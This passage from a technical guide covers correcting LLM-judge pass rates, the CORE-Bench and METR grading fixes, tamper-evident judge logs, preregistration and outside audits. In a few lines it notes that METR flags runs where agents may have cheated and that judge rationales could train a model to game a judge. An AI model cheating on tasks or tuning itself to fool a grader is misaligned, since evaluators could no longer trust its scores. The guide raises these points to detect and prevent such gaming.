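p = (0.66 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.933 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.60

The result is again 60%, since the figures come from the same table. The two methods give different results when someone applies the old labels to a different system. If the judge passes 75% of another system's answers, subtracting 6.0 points gives 69.0%, while the formula gives 73.2%. The formula assumes that a better system produces fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. That is plausible, but the judge's error rates may also change, for example if the new system writes longer answers and the judge passes bad answers more often when they are long.

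Afrin and Shihab give good reasons not to carry a correction over from one task to another. They fitted corrections to judges' confidence scores on one task and applied them to another, across 1,176 combinations of judge, task pair and answering model. One standard correction fitted on the original task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a simpler one fitted with just 16 labels from the new task. The two corrections used different formulas, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the labels, and the study tested confidence scores rather than pass rates. But Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can guarantee a good correction without labels from the new task or further assumptions. People should therefore grade a new sample for a new system or a new subject.

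### What the correction assumes

The most important requirement is that the sample be random. Suppose the evaluators had instead picked 200 suspicious-looking grades and found 45 undeserved passes and 15 undeserved fails. The same arithmetic would subtract 15 points and give 51.0%, but most of that drop would come from having gone looking for errors. They could correct for this only if they knew how likely each answer was to be sampled.

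The sample and the full log must also use the same grading set-up. After the parser fix, the judge's pass rate among graded answers is 629 ÷ 970, or 64.8%. The two parser faults also disappear from the sample, so the gap falls from 6.0 points to (18 − 8) ÷ 200, or 5.0 points, and the corrected rate is 59.8%. An evaluator who subtracted the old gap from the new pass rate would correct for the parser fault twice. If the evaluators use some of the labels to revise the judge's prompt, they need other labels for the correction.

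The result can be only as accurate as the human grades. Fixing the four human errors found among the disagreements would reduce the original gap to 5.0 points and raise the estimate from 60.0% to 61.0%, but any human errors among the agreements would remain.

The 60.0% pass rate covers only the 970 graded answers and corresponds to about 582 passes. The rate for all 1,000 answers could therefore be anywhere from 58.2% to 61.2%, before allowing for sampling error. Because only 30 grades are missing, people can grade those answers themselves.

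Replacing the judge's grades with the human ones in the sample corrects only the grades of the 200 answers that people read. The recalculated result would be 628 passes out of 970, or 64.7%, which still includes the judge's leniency on the other 770 answers.

Evaluators can check the correction with a second judge. Suppose it passes 58.0% of the 970 answers, eight points fewer than the first judge. In the sample, it passes 6 answers that people failed and fails 11 that people passed, so its gap is −2.5 points and its corrected rate is 60.5%, almost the same as the first judge's corrected rate. If the corrected rates still differed widely, the evaluators should check whether the sample was random.

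### CORE-Bench: correct answers outside the permitted range

Two well-known corrections show how this works in real evaluations. Both used programs as graders rather than LLM judges, but the evaluators likewise had to find wrong grades and correct a published score.

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to set up the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In December 2025, the benchmark's developers reported in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with their own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Nicholas Carlini then told them that it did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and when they checked, it scored 78%.

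Carlini had also found grading errors. The developers had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. The usual formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.97 × standard deviation

If all three runs give exactly the same number, the standard deviation and the width of the range are both zero. An agent then fails if its result differs in the last decimal place because its computer rounds differently. Other tasks had unclear instructions, and the grader rejected reasonable interpretations of them.

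The developers read Opus 4.5's responses to eight affected tasks and graded all eight as correct. They removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. The score rose to 95%, so the 17% underestimate that Kirgis and colleagues report is in percentage points.

The new scaffold accounted for 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and the grading accounted for the other 17. Without the intermediate figure of 78%, a reader might well have attributed the whole rise to one or the other.

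The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The percentages on Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page imply that Opus 4.5 passed 35 of 45 tasks. Eight more passes and one removed task would make that 43 of 44, or 97.7%, with one failure, but the post reports 95% and two failures. Perhaps the removed task was still counted in the total, since 43 of 45 is 95.6%, or perhaps one of the eight had already passed. A list of the old and new grades for each task would explain the discrepancy.

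The post also mentions no check of Opus 4.5's passes. It describes regrading only the failures, which could only raise the score. It doesn't describe regrading other models' answers to the same eight tasks either, so comparing the 95% with their older scores is unfair to them. The developers say many of these errors only appeared with capable agents, which sometimes solved a task in a correct way that nobody had anticipated. The grader's mistakes mattered less when the best score was about 20%, so the other models may have lost fewer points, but only regrading them would show how many.

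Kirgis and colleagues corrected results differently on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. They excluded the 25 of its 50 tasks that they judged faulty, which raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so the increase depends heavily on which tasks were excluded. An independent review by Amazon agreed with their judgments on 41 of the 50 tasks.

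### METR: a scoring bug with an unclear size

METR also scores its tasks automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the agent may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. This can catch undeserved passes, but it may miss a scoring program that fails good work.

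Something similar happened in 2025 with the scoring bug mentioned earlier, in METR's HCAST task set. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a post by METR, report a 16% underestimate for Sonnet 4.5 but don't specify what was underestimated. If the true success rate were 60%, the reported rate could have been 44% (16 percentage points lower) or about 50% (16% lower in relative terms). The 16% could also refer to the time horizon.

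METR's later documents don't clear this up. In January 2026, METR reported removing 15 tasks and updating 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. That report doesn't specifically mention the bug that affected Sonnet 4.5, and the list of updates on METR's results page has no entry for it.

The same list does record another correction, dated 3 March 2026, to a mistake in the statistical model that turns task results into time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR could recalculate the horizons from stored task results without rerunning any agents or changing any grades.

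### How to publish a correction

Evaluators should never overwrite a grade. They should keep the old one and add the new one, with the time, the person responsible and the reason. For one of the answers that the parser misread, the record might look like this:

```
{
  "item_id": "sci-0731",
  "grade_history": [
    {
      "grade": "pass",
      "set_by": "parser 1.4",
      "at": "2026-09-14T10:36:51Z"
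    },
    {
      "grade": "fail",
      "set_by": "parser 1.5",
      "author": "evaluator-2",
      "at": "2026-10-05T09:12:00Z",
      "reason": "Old parser read PASS in 'GRADE: PASS would be too
                 generous, so FAIL'"
    }
  ]
}
```

If the log held only the final "fail", nobody could calculate the published 64.0% from it or check how many grades the repair had changed.

Inspect's function for editing scores keeps a history of this kind. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, it also recalculates the overall results by default and can store who made the edit, when and why. The reason is optional, so a team should require one. Evaluators can mark a faulty item as invalid instead of deleting it, and record the same details.

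When evaluators regrade a whole log with Inspect, the new scores appear next to the old ones by default and go into a new file whose name ends in "-scored". Inspect also has an overwrite mode that removes the old scores. This mode is useful while developing a judge, but it's the wrong choice for a published result.

The difference estimate changes the overall pass rate without changing any individual grade, so it belongs in the published results and not in the grade history. The log should still identify the 200 sampled answers and include their human labels, so that others can repeat the calculation.

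A correction also needs to appear wherever readers can find the original score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page has a note about the manual regrading, but the leaderboard's page for Claude Code lists the uncorrected 77.78% for Opus 4.5 with no warning.

For the invented evaluation, a note next to the score could read:

> We corrected this result on 5 October 2026. We first published a pass rate of 64.0%, counting 30 missing grades as fails. Our code had recorded 11 of the judge's fails as passes, and human grades for a random sample of 200 answers show that the judge was also too lenient. We now estimate a pass rate of 59.8% (95% interval 54.9% to 64.8%) for the 970 graded answers. We have not yet corrected the scores of other systems, so this figure is not comparable with theirs.

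## Storing and sharing judge logs for an outside audit

Outsiders can check the corrected result of the invented evaluation only if the evaluators have kept their logs and will let someone read them. Storing the logs costs very little, but sharing them is harder because they contain the answer key.

### What storage costs

Storing judge logs costs much less than running the judge. A token is roughly four characters of English text, or four bytes. The Moon record is small, but a call with a long rubric, worked examples and a source document might use 6,800 tokens, and a thousand such calls take up about 27 megabytes. A thousand gradings of agent transcripts, at 200,000 tokens each, take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which costs a few cents a month in ordinary cloud storage. Sending those 200 million tokens to a judge would cost $400 at an assumed price of $2 per million.

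Storage grows faster when a judge reads the same text many times. If the evaluators ask about five criteria in separate calls, the same 1,000 transcripts fill 4 gigabytes, and four fifths of that is copies. Storing each transcript once under its hash, as suggested earlier, removes the copies, and the same method works for the parts of a prompt. The stored prompt for the Moon question could then look like this:

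```
"rendered_prompt_parts": [
  "4be07d13",   // opening instructions and rubric, saved once
  "c85a2f90",   // question and reference answer
  "d2487bc9",   // answer to grade
  "1e6f03ab"    // closing instructions, saved once
],
"rendered_prompt_hash": "7f19e4a5"
```

The recorder has to split the finished prompt into parts rather than take the parts from the template and the task log. Before discarding the full text, it should rejoin the parts and check that the result's hash matches the original's. Nobody should delete a shared text while any record still points to it, since losing one rubric would leave a gap in all 1,000 prompts that use it.

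### How long to keep each part

How long evaluators need their logs depends on what people do with the score. These periods are reasonable starting points:

| Material | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judge log, task log and human labels behind a published score | As long as anyone cites the score or compares others with it | Someone may dispute the score, or a provider may report a fault late |
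| Logs of debugging and tuning runs | A year after publication | An auditor may ask how the evaluators chose the final run |
| Text with personal data | The shortest period that the purpose and the law allow, fixed in advance | The risk to people grows with time, and the value for an audit shrinks |
| Hash lists and the list of runs | Indefinitely | They take up kilobytes and prove what the other files contained |

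The evaluation code has to last as long as the logs, because a commit identifier is useless once someone has deleted the repository. Logs in a binary format also need a plain-text copy, or a reader in five years may have to find old software to open them.

### Showing that nobody changed the log afterwards

An outsider has no particular reason to believe that the log is the same as on the day of the run. The evaluators could have changed a few fails to passes before handing it over. They can rule this out by committing themselves to the log before they publish the result:

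1. When the run ends, a script computes a hash of each of the 1,000 records, exactly as saved, and writes the hashes into a list.
2. The script then computes one hash of the whole list.
3. The evaluators publish this single hash, or lodge it with someone outside the team who notes the date.
4. They publish the pass rate of 64.0%.
5. An auditor later computes all the hashes again from the log and compares the final one with the lodged one.

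If anyone has changed even one grade since step 3, the final hashes will differ. The auditor can also use the stored list to find which record changed. The lodged hash reveals nothing about the questions or answers, so evaluators can publish it even when the log is confidential.

The hash has to be stored where the evaluators can't edit it, because anyone who can rewrite the log can also rewrite a list of hashes stored next to it. It also has to be stored in full. The eight-character hashes printed in this example are good for spotting accidental changes, but they have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could try variants of a record until one matched. A full SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a record and keep the same hash.

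If the evaluators add a corrected grade to the original log, its hash will no longer match the lodged one. They should therefore leave that log unchanged and put the corrections of 5 October in a new file with its own lodged hash.

### False records and missing runs

A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the evaluators lodged it, but the record could have been false from the start. The hash would still match if the evaluators had invented the judge's responses or their recorder had saved the wrong prompts. An auditor can look for evidence of these problems by, for example, sending some of the stored prompts to the same judge or comparing the log with the provider's usage records.

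Hashes also can't show that the evaluators disclosed every run. They could grade the 1,000 answers four times, lodge a hash for each run, and report only the run with the highest pass rate.

Registering runs in advance makes this much harder. Before each run, the evaluators register its number, purpose, items, judge, rubric version and rule for missing grades. In the invented evaluation, the published result comes from run 7, so an auditor would expect entries for runs 1 to 6 and could ask to see their logs. If a run 8 was also registered for the same purpose but had no log, the evaluators would have to explain it. The International Network calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations and describes a stricter version, in which the team approves the experiments and drafts of the report before it starts work with the model.

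Someone could still cheat by doing an unregistered run, which the provider's invoice can help detect. If the registered runs account for 4,000 judge calls but the invoice lists 9,000, the auditor should ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as another project on the same account.

### Why publish the log, and why not

The best reason to publish logs is that outsiders find faults in them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and compared the scores item by item with the official records. On one benchmark, the Pythia model's official responses were empty and scored zero, while its new responses contained text and scored slightly above zero. On another, the two runs followed the same recipe but contained different questions because the order of rows in the source data had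 changed. The averages alone would have shown that the scores differed, but not why.

Outside checks are also rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

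Published logs can also save money. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever repository would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent evaluations, which are more expensive.

The main argument against publishing judge logs is that it can ruin the test, because developers may train later models on anything public, deliberately or not. A judge log is even better training material than the questions alone because it contains the reference answers, the rubric and hundreds of explanations of why an answer passed or failed. A developer could also use the rationales to train a model to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Scale AI has kept the data of its chemistry benchmark DualChem private, and its policy head told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models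 overfit to widely distributed tests.

Logs can also contain personal data, for instance when the evaluation uses real conversations or the records name the human graders. In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the answers may be hazardous. Deleting a hazardous answer isn't enough, because the judge's rationale often quotes it and the rubric may list the steps a correct answer needs.

These are strong reasons not to put every log on the internet, but none of them justifies showing the log to nobody.

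### Different access for different readers

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED) proposes that evaluators share information by default but withhold three kinds of material: hazardous datasets, methods of breaking a model's safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. The proposal also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may get sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings to fix their systems.

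For the invented evaluation, this could mean:

| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Rubric, prompt template, judge snapshot and settings; numbers of passes, fails and missing grades; the table comparing judge and human grades; the lodged hash; a few complete records for questions that the evaluators won't use again |
| Outside auditor | Both complete logs, all human labels and the list of runs, under a confidentiality agreement |
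| Developer of the evaluated system | Its own system's answers and grades, with a description of recurring faults |

The developer's row leaves out the reference answers because the developer has the strongest reason to train on them. For dangerous topics, the public row would also have to include less. ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples.

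How much of a test set to hold back is still an open question. ISED argues that the proportion has to be large, because developers can generate new training questions from the published ones. Some tests are closed altogether. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. With a closed test, outsiders depend even more on an auditor who can read the judge log.

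Removing a name from a record changes the record's hash. To let an auditor verify a redacted record, the evaluators can hash each field separately and compute the record's hash from the field hashes. They can then replace one field with its hash and leave the rest readable. Each field needs a long random string added before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches a hidden grade. A label such as "removed: personal data" should replace the text, so that nobody mistakes a redacted field for an empty one.

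### What two public formats record about the judge

Evaluators who want to publish part of a log can use the shared format for evaluation results from Every Eval Ever, a project that Batzner and colleagues describe. The project also has a public repository, which held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models by May 2026. Contributors can leave out details they don't have, and converters translate results from HELM, Inspect and another common evaluation tool into the format.

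In version 0.2.0 of the format, a contributor can add a block about LLM judges to a result. The block must include at least one judge model and the prompt template. The judge's temperature, its weight in a panel and the rule for combining several judges are optional. An additional file can hold one line per item, and Batzner and colleagues list its contents as prompts, model outputs, references, scores and metadata. For the Moon question, a reader could find the system's answer, the grade and the template, but the rendered prompt and the judge's raw output have no obvious place except the free-form details. Evaluators could also put a link to the judge log and the log's hash there. The format is still changing, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* collects comments on version 0.2.2.

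Contributors often leave even basic fields empty. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across 31 source formats, only 23% of rows included the evaluated model's temperature. Contributors probably record judge settings even less often.

The repository helps protect against tampering because nobody can delete or quietly overwrite an accepted record, and corrections and retractions appear as such. When two sources reported 63.7 and 48.8 for the same Llama model on the same benchmark, the repository kept both results, with the details that might explain the gap.

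*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) has 27 questions about the design of an evaluation rather than its results. They cover who made the evaluation, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. If a model does the grading, Bordes and colleagues want the documentation to give the judge model, the prompting strategy, the temperature and the measured agreement with other judges or with people.

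Their own example doesn't fully meet this standard. The factsheet for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, reports the judge's agreement with people but identifies the judge only as "GPT-4", with no version or temperature. It also describes MT-Bench as a continuously updated arena, which seems to confuse it with Chatbot Arena, a separate project by the same group. If experts can make these mistakes on a famous benchmark, readers shouldn't treat a completed questionnaire as evidence of what happened in a particular run. A factsheet is a good introduction for an auditor, but the auditor still needs the judge log.

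### What official texts ask for

Official bodies have published several texts on the subject, and evaluators are free to ignore most of them.

NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, is the most detailed US text. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft for voluntary use. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still linked to the draft.

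Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes two recommendations from the draft. Evaluators should consider reporting results for each item as well as averages, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice". The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for evaluating the safety of agents. In their work on customer-service agents, reading full transcripts revealed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores didn't show. However, a transcript of the evaluated system is a task log, so an evaluator could release every transcript and still keep the judge's logs private.

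The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. The International Network reports that Appendix 3 of this chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result follows from the test and not from a flaw in it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, although the EU AI Act behind it is binding law. If an LLM judge did the grading, it's hard to see how anyone could demonstrate reproducibility without judge records. Evaluators who work for a signatory should also check the code itself to see whether the company must supply samples of evaluation inputs and outputs. If it must, they should keep the matching judge records.

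| Text | Status | Relevant request |
|---|---|---|
| International Network's guidance | Voluntary | Keep task logs and judge logs, and label each run's purpose |
| ISED's post | Voluntary | Disclose the judge's prompt and model version, and how far people checked its grades |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, published as a draft | Consider reporting results per item; releasing transcripts is an emerging practice |
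| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary to sign | Show that evaluations are valid and reproducible |

### An outsider's audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor with full access checks the original 64.0%. It makes sense to start with the checks that a script can run on the whole log, because they take little work and a failure may make the later steps pointless. For example, there is no reason to regrade 1,000 prompts if they lack the rubric.

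1. **Match records with items.** The auditor compares the final hash with the lodged one, then checks that each of the 1,000 questions has exactly one final grade and that the list of runs has no unexplained gaps.
2. **Recompute the average.** The auditor counts the grades in the log and confirms that they give 64.0%, with the 30 missing grades counted as fails.
3. **Rebuild the prompts.** The auditor writes a short script that fills the published template with the full answers from the task log, and compares the hashes with those of the stored prompts. Say 948 match and 52 don't, and all 52 belong to long answers. The evaluators' code has evidently been shortening answers. Running that code again would not have revealed this, because it would have shortened the same answers in the same way. The auditor also reads a few prompts, since matching hashes can't show that the template itself is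 complete.
4. **Parse the raw outputs again.** An independent parser finds the 11 fails that the evaluators' code had recorded as passes.
5. **Regrade a sample.** The auditor sends 60 stored prompts to the same model snapshot. In the earlier repeat, 5.4% of grades changed, so about three changes would be normal. If 15 grades changed, the auditor would have to ask whether the provider had altered the model, whether the recorded settings were wrong or whether the stored responses were genuine.
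6. **Have people grade a sample blind.** Graders chosen by the auditor apply the rubric to the full answers without seeing the judge's grades or the evaluators' human labels. If they agree with the judge on about 52 of 60 answers, that is consistent with the 86% the evaluators found. With so few answers the margin is about nine percentage points either way, so this step can expose a badly wrong figure but can't confirm a precise one.

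An auditor who can't call the judge, perhaps because the provider has retired it, can still do everything except step 5.

### How many records to check

If the evaluators will let an auditor see only some of the records, the auditor should first receive the complete list of hashes and then choose the records at random. The sample would prove very little if the evaluators chose it, or if they could still change the log after learning which records the auditor had chosen.

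Suppose the auditor checks 60 random records, rebuilding each prompt and parsing each response, and finds no mismatch. Some of the other 940 records could still be faulty. If the true share of faulty records were m, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be (1 − m)^60. The auditor looks for the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^60 = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the records are faulty. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of records checked:

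| Random records checked, no mismatch found | Upper limit for faulty records (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 150 | About 2% |
| 300 | About 1% |

For a log of only 1,000 records, the true limits are slightly lower because the sample is a noticeable part of the log. If the auditor finds one mismatch among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%, but the cause matters more than the number. The auditor has reason to search for other long answers if the mismatch is a shortened answer, or to parse the whole log again if a grade contradicts the raw output.

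A limit of 5% is enough to rule out a widespread fault, such as a template that lost its rubric halfway through the run, but not to confirm the pass rate to a decimal place, since 50 wrong grades in the same direction would move it by five points. If someone had deliberately altered 10 of the 1,000 grades before lodging the hash, a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). The auditor needs every raw output to find those changes, and a script can then compare all 1,000 with the recorded grades in seconds.
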